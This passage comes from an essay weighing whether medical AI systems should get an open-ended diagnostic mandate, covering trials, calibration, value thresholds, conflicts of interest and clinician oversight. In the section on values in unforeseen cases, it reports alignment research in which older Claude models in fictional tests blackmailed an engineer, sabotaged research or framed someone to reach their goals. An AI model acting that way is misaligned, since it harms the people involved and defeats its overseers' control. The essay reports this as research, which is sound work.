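There were no stops in 98 chats, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) reports that doctors wrote better treatment plans than AMIE. That matters for an instruction to find out what is wrong "and deal with it", because planning treatment is a separate skill from diagnosis.

### When members of the public supply the facts

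A patient who consults a chatbot at home has to decide what to mention. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well such consultations work in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what the patient should do, on a scale from self-care to an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally turn to at home.

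| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people who used chatbots did no better than the control group. Many left out important details. Others received several suggestions, including a correct one, but chose a wrong one.

The three models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions, as AMIE and MAI-DxO are designed to do. That should help when people leave out details, but it would help less when they choose badly among the answers. Participants were also following a script, and someone in real pain may describe it better, or may be too frightened to describe it well. Not all the findings count against autonomy. A system that ordered the right test itself would spare the patient from having to pick out the good advice, though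 it would still depend on what the patient told it.

OpenAI's figure for emergency advice is more than 99%, but another test produced a much worse result. In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health had underrated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies in their test. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but missed less obvious dangers, such as acid building up in the blood of someone with diabetes. OpenAI has updated its models since then, which may explain part of the gap. The choice of emergencies probably explains some of it too, because a test with more textbook cases is easier to pass.

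### What an average leaves out

Even if everyone agreed on the average accuracy, that figure would not show whom the errors affect. In this invented example, a system and a doctor both see the same 10,000 patients.

| | Patients | System correct | Doctor correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common illness | 9,500 | 9,025 (95%) | 8,550 (90%) |
| Rare illness | 500 | 200 (40%) | 325 (65%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,225 (92%) | 8,875 (89%) |

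MAI-DxO's results suggest that people with rare diseases that appear in journals may be better off with the system than with a doctor, since those are the cases where it beat generalists most easily. The system wins on average, but it may be weaker with other patients, such as those who describe a common disease in an unusual way.

Small tests can't locate the gaps in a system's expertise. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* tested older models, and the best two each diagnosed 30 of 47 cases correctly, or 64%. With so few cases, each model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 76%, and 47 cases can cover only a small fraction of the thousands of rare diseases.

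The patients in a test may also differ from those who would use the system. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston took part in the AMIE study and supplied the emergency charts, and Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO there. Results from one American teaching hospital are a poor guide to how a system would perform in a clinic in rural Tanzania, where different diseases cause a cough and many of the tests a model might order aren't available.

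### The same question, asked again

A patient gets one answer and needs to know whether the system would have given the same one on another day. Researchers often don't check. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, one investigator put each of 40 cases to each of four models only once. In the Oxford study, two chatbot users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was told to get emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

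The best current figures on consistency come from outside medicine. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of answering all four variants correctly, four times each, averaged only 85.8%.

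If a model's errors fell at random, a single-try score of 97% would give it about a 61% chance of answering a question correctly on all 16 tries. The actual figure is much higher, which means that the errors cluster on certain questions. Most users are therefore less likely to get a wrong answer than the 97% score suggests, but someone whose question falls in a cluster is more likely to get one, and asking again may not help.

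The exam probably overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working alone answered 91% of a sample of the questions correctly, but nobody tested their consistency by asking them each question four times. Doctors contradict themselves too, so a fair test in medicine would measure the consistency of both doctors and models.

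Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, though only 58% of the questions included an image. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. A system with a wide mandate would have to assess rashes, X-rays and swollen ankles, and we can infer little about how well it would do that from strong results on written cases.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

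A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence are right. Good calibration allows a system's confidence to show when a question is beyond its competence. Systems with the same accuracy can differ in calibration. The two invented systems below each diagnose 1,000 patients and get 850 right.

| | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong |
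|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 780 | 20 | 70 | 130 |
| System B | 690 | 110 | 160 | 40 |

If each system escalates the 200 patients it is unsure about, A makes 20 mistakes among the 800 it decides alone, or 2.5%, while B makes 110, or about 14%. Although the two systems have the same overall accuracy, a clinic could consider giving A a wide mandate but would be foolish to give one to B.

MAI-DxO gives a diagnosis once its certainty passes a threshold, so its safety in a clinic would depend heavily on which of the two systems it resembles. Its accuracy scores don't show which. Goodman and Morgan think AI judges its own limits poorly, which is a reason to doubt that a general model would behave like System A unless there is evidence from patients like those it will see.

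### A trial that could settle the question

According to Сизов, patients in Microsoft's planned Boston study will get their usual care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO, so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the physicians'. EconoTimes reports no start date. Since the study will include ordinary patients, it could show how often the system suspects disease in healthy people. It can't show the results of acting on the system's decisions, because nobody will act on them during the study.

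Testing whether the system has this expertise would take a randomised trial. Clinics would enrol everyone who arrived with a new complaint and randomly assign half of them to the system, which would have an open-ended mandate and the power to escalate. The other half would get the area's usual care. Over the next six months, researchers independent of the developer would count the serious illnesses missed in each group, along with needless tests and treatments. They would report the results separately for patient groups named in advance, and they would run a sample of cases through the system repeatedly.

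Such a trial would be large. Suppose that usual care misses 5 serious illnesses per 1,000 patients and that the health authority would tolerate at most 7.5. If the system were as good as usual care, researchers would need about 10,000 patients in each half of the trial for an 80% chance of showing that it stayed within the limit. Each half would be about a hundred times the size of the AMIE study. Tests alongside usual care, and then a period with sign-off, would have to come before the trial.

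The objection from expertise would be much weaker for clinics like those in the trial if the system missed no more illness than usual care, both overall and in each of the named groups, and escalated most of the cases it would have got wrong. If it did well overall but made confident mistakes in one group, such as people with several illnesses at once, the clinics could exclude that group and keep the rest of the mandate. Confident mistakes scattered across patients with nothing in common would most damage the case for a wide mandate, because the clinics could not prevent them by excluding particular groups.

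Developers now replace their models within months, so even a successful version might be off the market before the six-month follow-up ended. The researchers would need to decide in advance how different a new version could be for the result to still apply.

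## Does the system have the values that a wide mandate presupposes?

A system that estimated every probability correctly would still need a way to decide what to do about a 5% chance of cancer. The decision depends, as with the tuberculosis software, on how one weighs a missed case against a false alarm. Under a narrow mandate, people can make such judgements in advance, but an open-ended mandate leaves most of them to the system.

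The case of the man with the cough shows how early these judgements arise. The most likely cause may be acid reflux, but a tumour would be the worst for him and tuberculosis the worst for his family. Which of these to rule out first depends partly on whose harm counts, and how much. Someone must also decide how sure to be before telling him what he has, and when to stop testing, since another scan could always find something.

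### Deriving the decision threshold

Let M be the harm of missing a case, F the harm of a false alarm, and p the probability that the patient has the disease. Sending her home risks a missed case, with an expected harm of p × M. Referring her risks a false alarm, with an expected harm of (1 − p) × F. Referral is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

The formula assumes that correct decisions do no harm, meaning that a referral catches the cancer in time and a healthy person sent home loses nothing. Only the ratio of M to F matters, so nobody has to estimate either one separately.

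If a missed melanoma counts as 50 times worse than a needless referral, the threshold for referral is 1/51, or about 2%. If it counts as 10 times worse, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. When a patient's mole has a 5% chance of being melanoma, a clinic using the first ratio would refer her and a clinic using the second would send her home, even though both agree on the 5%.

The ratio also affects when to stop testing. If a patient has a 1% chance of melanoma and a further test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, a positive result would raise her chance to about 4%. With a threshold of 9%, neither result could change the decision, so the test would be pointless. With a threshold of 2%, a positive result would lead to a referral, so the test might be worth doing.

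Anyone can also run the formula backwards, since a threshold of p implies a ratio of (1 − p) / p. NICE's 2015 guidance on suspected cancer generally recommends urgent investigation of adults whose risk is 3% or more. Taken at face value, that threshold implies that a missed cancer is about 32 times worse than a needless referral. DERM's sensitivity target is higher for melanoma than for basal cell carcinoma, which reflects a decision that missing a melanoma is worse. People can find these choices in the thresholds and targets, and so can dispute them.

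Nobody writes down a ratio for each of the thousands of illnesses that an open-ended mandate covers, but a general model behaves as if it had one whenever it recommends a test or advises a patient to wait. The ratio comes from a mix of the text the model learned from, the answers its trainers rewarded and the instructions its operator added, and perhaps none of those people ever thought about moles. A GP doesn't write her ratios down either, but a patient who finds her too cautious can see a different GP.

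### Watson for Oncology and the patient's own values

Bioethicist Rosalind McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019) makes the best-known argument that medical AI should adapt to each patient's values. Its example is Watson for Oncology, a program that IBM sold to cancer hospitals. The program used a patient's record and its training by oncologists at a New York cancer centre to sort the possible treatments into green, amber and red groups. It ranked the treatments by how long patients survived free of disease.

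Many patients would choose that goal, but others would give up some months of life to avoid the nausea of another round of chemotherapy. McDougall objected that the program applied one set of values to everyone, and that nothing on the screen showed the doctor or the patient that values were involved. Patients could discuss the list afterwards, but by then the ranking had already made some options look better than others. She wanted "value-flexible" systems, in which the patient's priorities would shape the ranking from the start.

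Watson's record is consistent with her worry but doesn't prove it. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* reviews 26 studies of the program, in which its agreement with hospital cancer teams ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement was generally lower for older patients and advanced disease, where patients are most likely to have to choose between a longer life and a tolerable one. It was also lower where hospitals couldn't easily get the recommended drugs, which has nothing to do with patients' values. Some of the advice may also have been bad. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) cites a report that Watson often recommended "unsafe and incorrect" treatments because its makers had trained it on hypothetical patients and the opinions of a few experts.

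*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) also warns of "machine paternalism" but considers flexible design unnecessary. If doctors understand what a system is designed to maximise, they can explain this to patients and ask what matters to them. That would have been a reasonable way to use Watson, which only advised. It doesn't help patients when the system orders tests itself and there is no doctor to explain its goals.

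The natural solution for such a patient is to let her set the ratio. The system could ask how many needless appointments she would accept to avoid finding one melanoma late, and then compute her threshold from her answer. Software can have this conversation, which many doctors don't have time for. This approach should work well for people who already know what they want, such as a man who has had cancer for years and has decided against more chemotherapy.

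Most people with a new mole have never considered the question, and their answers may depend on how it is put. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carried some risk of immediate death but offered better long-term survival. Eighteen percent chose radiation when the figures were given as chances of surviving, and 44% did when the same figures were given as chances of dying. A system that asks only one version of such a question could largely determine the answer while appearing to follow the patient's wishes.

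The system could ask the patient both versions of the question and rely on her answer only if it stayed the same. Otherwise it could use a published default, tell her what it is and let her change it. That would be more honest than using a hidden ratio, though somebody would still have to choose the default.

Each patient's preference can't settle everything either. The man with the cough may accept a risk of untreated tuberculosis for himself, but his family and fellow passengers haven't agreed to share it. If every patient with a mole asked for a 2% threshold, urgent skin clinics might fill up and people with cancer might wait longer. An open-ended mandate therefore also requires public values, which individual preferences can't supply.

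### What language models favour

The most thorough attempt to measure the values of language models comes from Isaac Kohane's group at Harvard Medical School. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, use four values from a standard framework in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public good fairly). Their method has four steps:

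1. They wrote 50 dilemmas with a language model's help, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient against his will or discharge him.
2. They labelled each option by whether it promoted, violated or left untouched each of the four values. Two physicians reviewed every case.
3. Twelve models answered every case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each case once.
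4. A statistical model estimated the weight on each value that best explained each participant's choices.

Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range of most individual physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. A patient who wanted to refuse treatment might therefore get quite different advice depending on which chatbot she used.

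The models were also far more uniform than the physicians. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the physicians' votes. But in 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten, and it was no less consistent where physicians disagreed more. Suppose physicians split 55 to 45 on a case. If 1,000 such patients each saw a different physician, about 550 would get one recommendation and 450 the other, whereas nearly all would get the same one if they used the same model.

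Chandak and colleagues see this uniformity as a danger, and it is one if the model's values are unusual. But the variety among doctors isn't ideal either, because the values that guide a patient's care then depend on which doctor she gets rather than on what she wants. The study leaves open the more useful question of whether a model can change its priorities to match the patient's.

Its percentages also look more precise than they are. When other physicians relabelled the cases, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models, although mostly the same models remained furthest from the physicians. The physicians were volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals. Companies have since replaced several of the models.

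Different dilemmas can also produce a different ranking. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models, and all of them put justice first, usually as equal shares. When autonomy and the patient's benefit conflicted, the models consistently preferred autonomy, but they differed on whether benefiting the patient should outweigh avoiding harm. Dilemmas about rare diseases often concern who gets a scarce or expensive treatment, so justice may be more prominent in them than it would be in a GP's surgery.

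Models can respond in opposite ways to similar dilemmas. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) presented models with two patients who needed the same treatment and differed only in that one used to have an unhealthy habit. The models overwhelmingly chose between them at random, which is a defensible way to avoid punishing people for past habits. But an earlier study of kidney allocation by Dickerson and colleagues found that models rarely agreed to flip a coin. The later paper attributes the difference to its own patients being identical in every other respect.

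### Whether wording changes the decision

Chandak and colleagues tested whether their results depended on wording. When they paraphrased the ethically important sentences, sometimes changing every word, fewer than 9% of the models' choices changed, compared with 3% when they repeated the original question. Reversing the ethical content of those sentences changed 23% of choices. This suggests that the models respond more to meaning than to phrasing, though they still made the same choice in about three-quarters of the reversed cases.

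Other changes matter more. Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard (2026), in *Beyond Binary Audits*, asked models how much of an opioid to prescribe after surgery, a decision that weighs pain against the risk of addiction. An expert had marked a one-week supply as correct for every patient. When the choice was between one week and four, GPT-5.4 agreed with the expert 86% of the time. Agreement fell to 59% when the researchers added a two-week option and "none of the above" without changing anything about the patients. Giving the models medical guidelines to consult reduced the average loss of accuracy from 21 percentage points to 14, but GPT-5.4's answers then varied with the order of the guideline passages.

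People are also drawn to middle options, so doctors might have shifted too. But the result shows a gap in tests like Chandak's, which offer two options and rule out a third. A system with an open-ended mandate would usually list its own options, and which ones it listed could change its choice.

Urgent language has an even larger effect. In *Framing Matters* (2026), wording that stressed time pressure changed 83.6% of choices among three options, and vivid personal stories changed 28.5%. A training method designed to reduce the problem lowered the figure for personal stories to 16.4%. Some response to urgency is reasonable, since a patient who says she can't wait may be revealing something about her illness. But a system that responds this strongly would favour patients who describe their symptoms dramatically over those who play them down.

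How an engineer sets up the software can also matter. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, asked four models which of two patients should have priority for treatment. One patient had an 85% chance of benefiting and the other had a slightly lower chance. They then added a social fact, such as the second patient's lower-income background, and asked again, sometimes including the model's first answer with the second question and sometimes leaving it out.

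In half of the 32 combinations of model and social fact, the effect of adding the fact clearly depended on whether the model could see its earlier answer. The fact usually helped the second patient more when the earlier answer was visible, possibly because the model took the added sentence as a hint that the questioner wanted the fact to count. A hospital's engineer would probably treat showing or hiding the earlier answer as a technical choice and never learn that it changed which patients came first.

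### The maker's interests

Anyone who makes or loses money on a diagnosis has an interest in its threshold. Suppose a missed case is 10 times worse than a false alarm, so the system should diagnose the illness when its probability is above 9%. A company that earns money each time its system prescribes gains whether or not the patient is ill, and an insurer that pays for the treatment loses either way. The table shows how the threshold changes if the system counts that gain or loss as half the harm of a false alarm.

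| Whose interest counts | Threshold | Patient with a 5% chance of disease | Patient with a 12% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the patient's | 9.1% | Goes home | Gets treatment |
| The patient's and the prescribing company's | 4.5% | Gets treatment | Gets treatment |
| The patient's and the insurer's | 13.6% | Goes home | Goes home |

In each row the system could estimate the probabilities perfectly, so testing the accuracy of its estimates would not reveal the bias. Each decision would also look reasonable by itself.

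Something similar has already happened with simpler software. In January 2020 Practice Fusion, an American seller of electronic medical records, agreed to pay $145 million to end federal investigations. It admitted taking money from an opioid manufacturer in return for designing alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids. Those alerts only advised doctors, but a system that prescribed by itself could have had the same effect without having to persuade anyone.

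Doctors have financial interests too, especially if they earn a fee for each procedure. But a company can change the threshold for every patient at once, and the sums could be large. Chandak and colleagues cite research finding that physicians' beliefs about the right treatment explain regional differences in American health spending better than patients' preferences or financial incentives do. Whoever decides which treatments a widely used system recommends would therefore have considerable influence over what insurers pay and drug companies earn.

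The Cicero Institute's model bill addresses these conflicts directly. Its August 2026 version imposes a duty of loyalty on companies whose systems act alone or under supervision:

- **Loyalty.** The company must act solely in the patient's best clinical interest, and must also look after the patient's money and convenience. It may not set up its system to favour its own finances over a similar treatment that is better value for the patient.
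- **Advertising.** Paid content, including sponsored results, may not appear during a consultation, diagnosis or treatment plan.
- **Steering.** The system may not favour a pharmacy, specialist or manufacturer affiliated with the company unless the patient gets a verifiable advantage, such as a lower price or faster treatment. The company must also disclose the connection.
- **Audits.** The state may analyse referrals and prescriptions. If the system recommends an affiliate much more often than the regional average, the law presumes illegal steering until the company proves otherwise.

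The advertising ban is clear and easy to check. The ban on steering has a wide exception, because one of the permitted advantages is "enhanced convenience through vertical integration". A company that owns both the diagnostic service and the pharmacy could nearly always claim that advantage. To rebut the presumption, it would rely on stored copies of its software's logic. Those copies needn't include another firm's language model, so they might not show a preference that came from that model.

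The steering rules also concern who gets the business, not how much there is. A company that earned money on every prescription could lower its prescribing threshold for all patients without recommending an affiliate. The general duty of loyalty should forbid this, but the presumption of guilt would not apply, so the state would have to prove its case. A better rule would require companies to publish their thresholds for common decisions and explain any change. Regulators could then check whether the system followed the published thresholds.

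### Values in cases nobody foresaw

Hart thought that people haven't settled what they want in cases they don't foresee. The same is true of the people who train a medical system, so the values they give it must carry over to cases they never discussed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the best evidence on when values carry over in this way.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines older Claude models that, in fictional tests, sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to reach their goals. The researchers tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often the misconduct still occurred.

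| Training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None of these | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Conversations in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma | About the same improvement, with far less text |

The last row matters most for a wide mandate because the good behaviour carried over from training conversations that were quite unlike the test. In those conversations, the person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on them also did better on a broader audit, whereas training on situations like the test improved the test score without reducing misconduct on separate audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written statement of Claude's values, together with stories about well-behaved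 AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

If the same holds in medicine, a system trained on thousands of correct decisions about moles and coughs could score very well on those complaints while its developer learned little about how it would handle a rare disease. Teaching it why a missed cancer matters more than a wasted afternoon might carry over better. But blackmail is plainly wrong, and a model that has learned to avoid it hasn't necessarily learned how many needless biopsies are justified to catch one melanoma early. Kutasov and colleagues also accept that their tests can't rule out misconduct in situations they didn't examine.

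More recent experience at Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training, which aims to give a model the intended values, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Together, the two papers show that some training carries over but much of it doesn't, which gives a clinic little reason to assume that a system's values will hold in a new kind of case.

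The system's explanations may not reveal the problem. Lindsey reports that one of Anthropic's latest models is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In the Harvard study, the models' explanations covered most of the values on both sides of a dilemma, even though their recommendations hardly varied. A patient could read a balanced discussion of her options without realising that the model nearly always favoured the same side.

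### Measuring the ratios a system uses

Researchers could measure a system's values without seeing inside it. They could present patients who differ only in their stated probability of melanoma, from 1% to 15%, and note the probability at which the system starts to refer them. If it refers at 3% but not at 2%, it treats a missed melanoma as between 32 and 49 times worse than a needless referral. If the probability were not stated, a system that underestimates the risk would look the same as one that gives too little weight to missing a cancer.

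They would then repeat the exercise with illnesses that the developer didn't know would be in the test, and vary the wording, the number of options and the order of the facts. Some patients would state a preference, such as avoiding hospital unless the danger was serious. Clinicians should answer the same cases, since they may be just as easily swayed. They could model this comparison on *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which changes the patient's gender, the style of writing or the format of a case, and gives the same versions to language models and clinicians.

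The objection from values would be much weaker if a system's ratios stayed within a published range on the undisclosed illnesses, changed when a patient stated a preference, and stayed the same when only the presentation changed. Auditors would also need to find no sign that the ratios followed the company's revenue. If the ratios held only for illnesses in the training data, a clinic could still use the system, but somebody would have to write down and test a ratio for each question, so the mandate would in effect be procedure-bound.

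No experiment can show what the published range should be. Two countries could run the same tests on the same system and reasonably choose different ratios, because one has more dermatologists or its people worry more about unnecessary surgery. A body that the public can question and overrule needs to make this kind of choice, as NICE did in its guidance on cancer referrals. No such body has yet set ratios for a general medical system.

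## Does human review make the decisions safer?

Until someone shows that a system has the expertise and the values for a wide mandate, the obvious precaution is to have a clinician check its work. Most of the mandates described so far depend on such checks. The checks protect patients only if clinicians can tell the system's mistakes from its correct decisions, and researchers have begun to measure how well they can.

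### What each kind of review can catch

Sign-off can stop a bad decision before it affects the patient. Retrospective review comes too late for that, but because no patient is waiting, the clinician can judge the case for herself before looking at the system's answer. In a third kind of review, people study the system's results across thousands of patients and decide whether it should keep its authority to diagnose.

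Some failures are visible only to people supervising the whole system. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) discusses the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. About 88% of its alerts were false alarms, yet hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone evaluated it independently. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not work out either figure.

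Sánchez's other example is software that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. American hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a version that used illness instead of cost, the share of Black patients among those chosen rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor who checked each prediction against the patient's bills would have found nothing wrong.

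Sign-off and supervision therefore can't replace each other. The dispute over whether the law should require a human in each case is about sign-off, and so is most of the evidence.

### When a reviewer adds accuracy

Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of correct decisions that she spoils. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

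e × c > (1 − e) × s.

The *JAMA* argument against compulsory review relies on the same reasoning, and recent experiments make it possible to put real numbers into the formula.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, collected 736 answers to multiple-choice questions from 46 doctors in dermatology. The doctors first answered alone, then saw the answer of a program that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the program's advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon only 23 right ones.

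Those counts show how much the program helped the doctors. We have to start from the program's answers to see how well the doctors would do as its reviewers. The published counts imply that the program was right 87.5% of the time, so it did better alone than the doctors did with its help. The table scales the results to 1,000 cases.

| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 784 | 42 | 826 |
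| Doctor's final answer wrong | 91 | 83 | 174 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

The doctors corrected 42 of the program's 125 errors, or 34%, but gave a wrong answer in 91 of the 875 cases it had got right, or 10%. That left 174 errors, compared with 125 if they had accepted every answer. At these rates, they would improve on a program only if it was wrong more than about 24% of the time.

However, the doctors were answering test questions rather than approving or rejecting decisions. A doctor whose job is to sign off on someone else's plan might change it less often.

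### Google's test of sign-off

Google has tested sign-off on a much wider question, in which a patient reports a complaint and nobody says in advance what the possible answers are. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe g-AMIE, a version of the history-taking chatbot AMIE that may not give patients individual advice. It works in five steps:

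1. The chatbot questions the patient by text, draws up a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to choose between them.
2. A second AI agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient.
3. The chatbot summarises what it has learned, and the patient can correct it.
4. The system drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient, with a diagnosis and a plan.
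5. A primary care physician reads the note and the transcript, makes any edits, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, each performed once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The two human groups, of 20 people each, had to follow the same rules as g-AMIE, including the ban on advice. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the drafts without knowing their source. A separate panel of physicians judged the results.

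| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Ranked the correct diagnosis first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overall quality after review, favourable ratings | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

The most important result, in the last row, is that the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. This may be partly because its drafts were better to begin with, so reviewers had fewer mistakes to fix and more chances to introduce new ones.

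But besides revising diagnoses, the reviewers improved follow-up arrangements, often added advice to seek more urgent care, and consistently corrected details that the system had invented or misremembered. For example, one of g-AMIE's notes left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so described an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Correcting one such error could matter more than slightly improving several lists of diagnoses, but it would barely change an average rating of diagnostic quality.

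Reviewing a draft took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician could review 50 drafts in the time needed for 30 consultations. Reviewers still found the work tiring, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to compare AI with ordinary practice. The consultations were simulated and text-only, and the clinicians had no training in a way of working that was new to them. Physicians usually discuss possible diagnoses with a patient as they go, so the ban on advice probably reduced their performance more than the software's. Reviewers couldn't ask the patient a quick question, though doing so might have improved their edits. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study.

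### Physicians with AI against AI alone

The best-known early trial is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to the model. Access hardly changed their scores, although GPT-4 alone did far better than either group. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, then found that two more-structured ways of working with AI both helped.

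*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 clinicians on complex kidney cases with a newer model, GPT-5. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), the exception to the pattern, eye doctors diagnosed cases before and after seeing AMIE's answer. The studies scored answers differently, so the figures in the table are comparable only within a row.

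| Study | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, residents | 90% | 89% | 83% |
| The same study, fellows | 78% | 86% | 83% |

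In the kidney trial, the physicians erred mainly by ignoring good advice. In 178 cases, GPT-5 was right and the physician's first answer was wrong, but the physician adopted its suggestion in only 85 of them. Bad advice turned only 1 of 69 correct answers into a wrong one. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a similar result for 227 radiologists, who on average gained nothing from AI assistance because they gave it too little weight, an error called automation neglect.

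The eye doctors' results show that the machine doesn't always do better alone. The residents were more accurate than AMIE and remained so after seeing its answers, so requiring their approval would have removed errors. The fellows and AMIE did slightly better together than either did alone, though the gap between 86% and 83% could easily be due to chance.

All of these studies used written cases or prepared questions, which someone had already organized into a clear account of one illness. Doctors may add more when the account is incomplete and they can examine the patient. Bentegeac and colleagues say their results can't justify replacing physicians with AI.

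### Accepting wrong advice

Other experiments show doctors making the opposite mistake, automation bias. In one that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists ratings of mammograms that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust. When a later rating was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made 12 of the 40 later ratings wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

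A system can also mislead reviewers when it misses a disease. In an eye-tracking study, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined cases that included cancers the AI had failed to mark. Their median sensitivity for those cancers was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

Training doesn't reliably stop physicians from accepting an AI system's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors, and that group scored 14 points lower than the other after statistical adjustment. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show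 whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Citations meant to help doctors check a program can instead lead them to abandon correct answers. In the dermatology study, when the program was wrong and doctors had first been right, they kept their answer 92% of the time if they thought none of the program's sources supported its answer. If they thought one did, they kept their own only 35% of the time (8 of 23 cases).

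Doctors can therefore be too sceptical of good advice and too trusting of bad advice, sometimes in the same experiment. Urging them to trust the machine more would lead them to overrule fewer of its correct decisions, but also to catch fewer of its errors. They need help telling good advice from bad. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them deliberately wrong. Some physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The other models did much of the checking. If their ratings are good enough to warn a physician, a clinic could also use them to decide which cases need a physician.

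### Using AI to decide who needs a second reader

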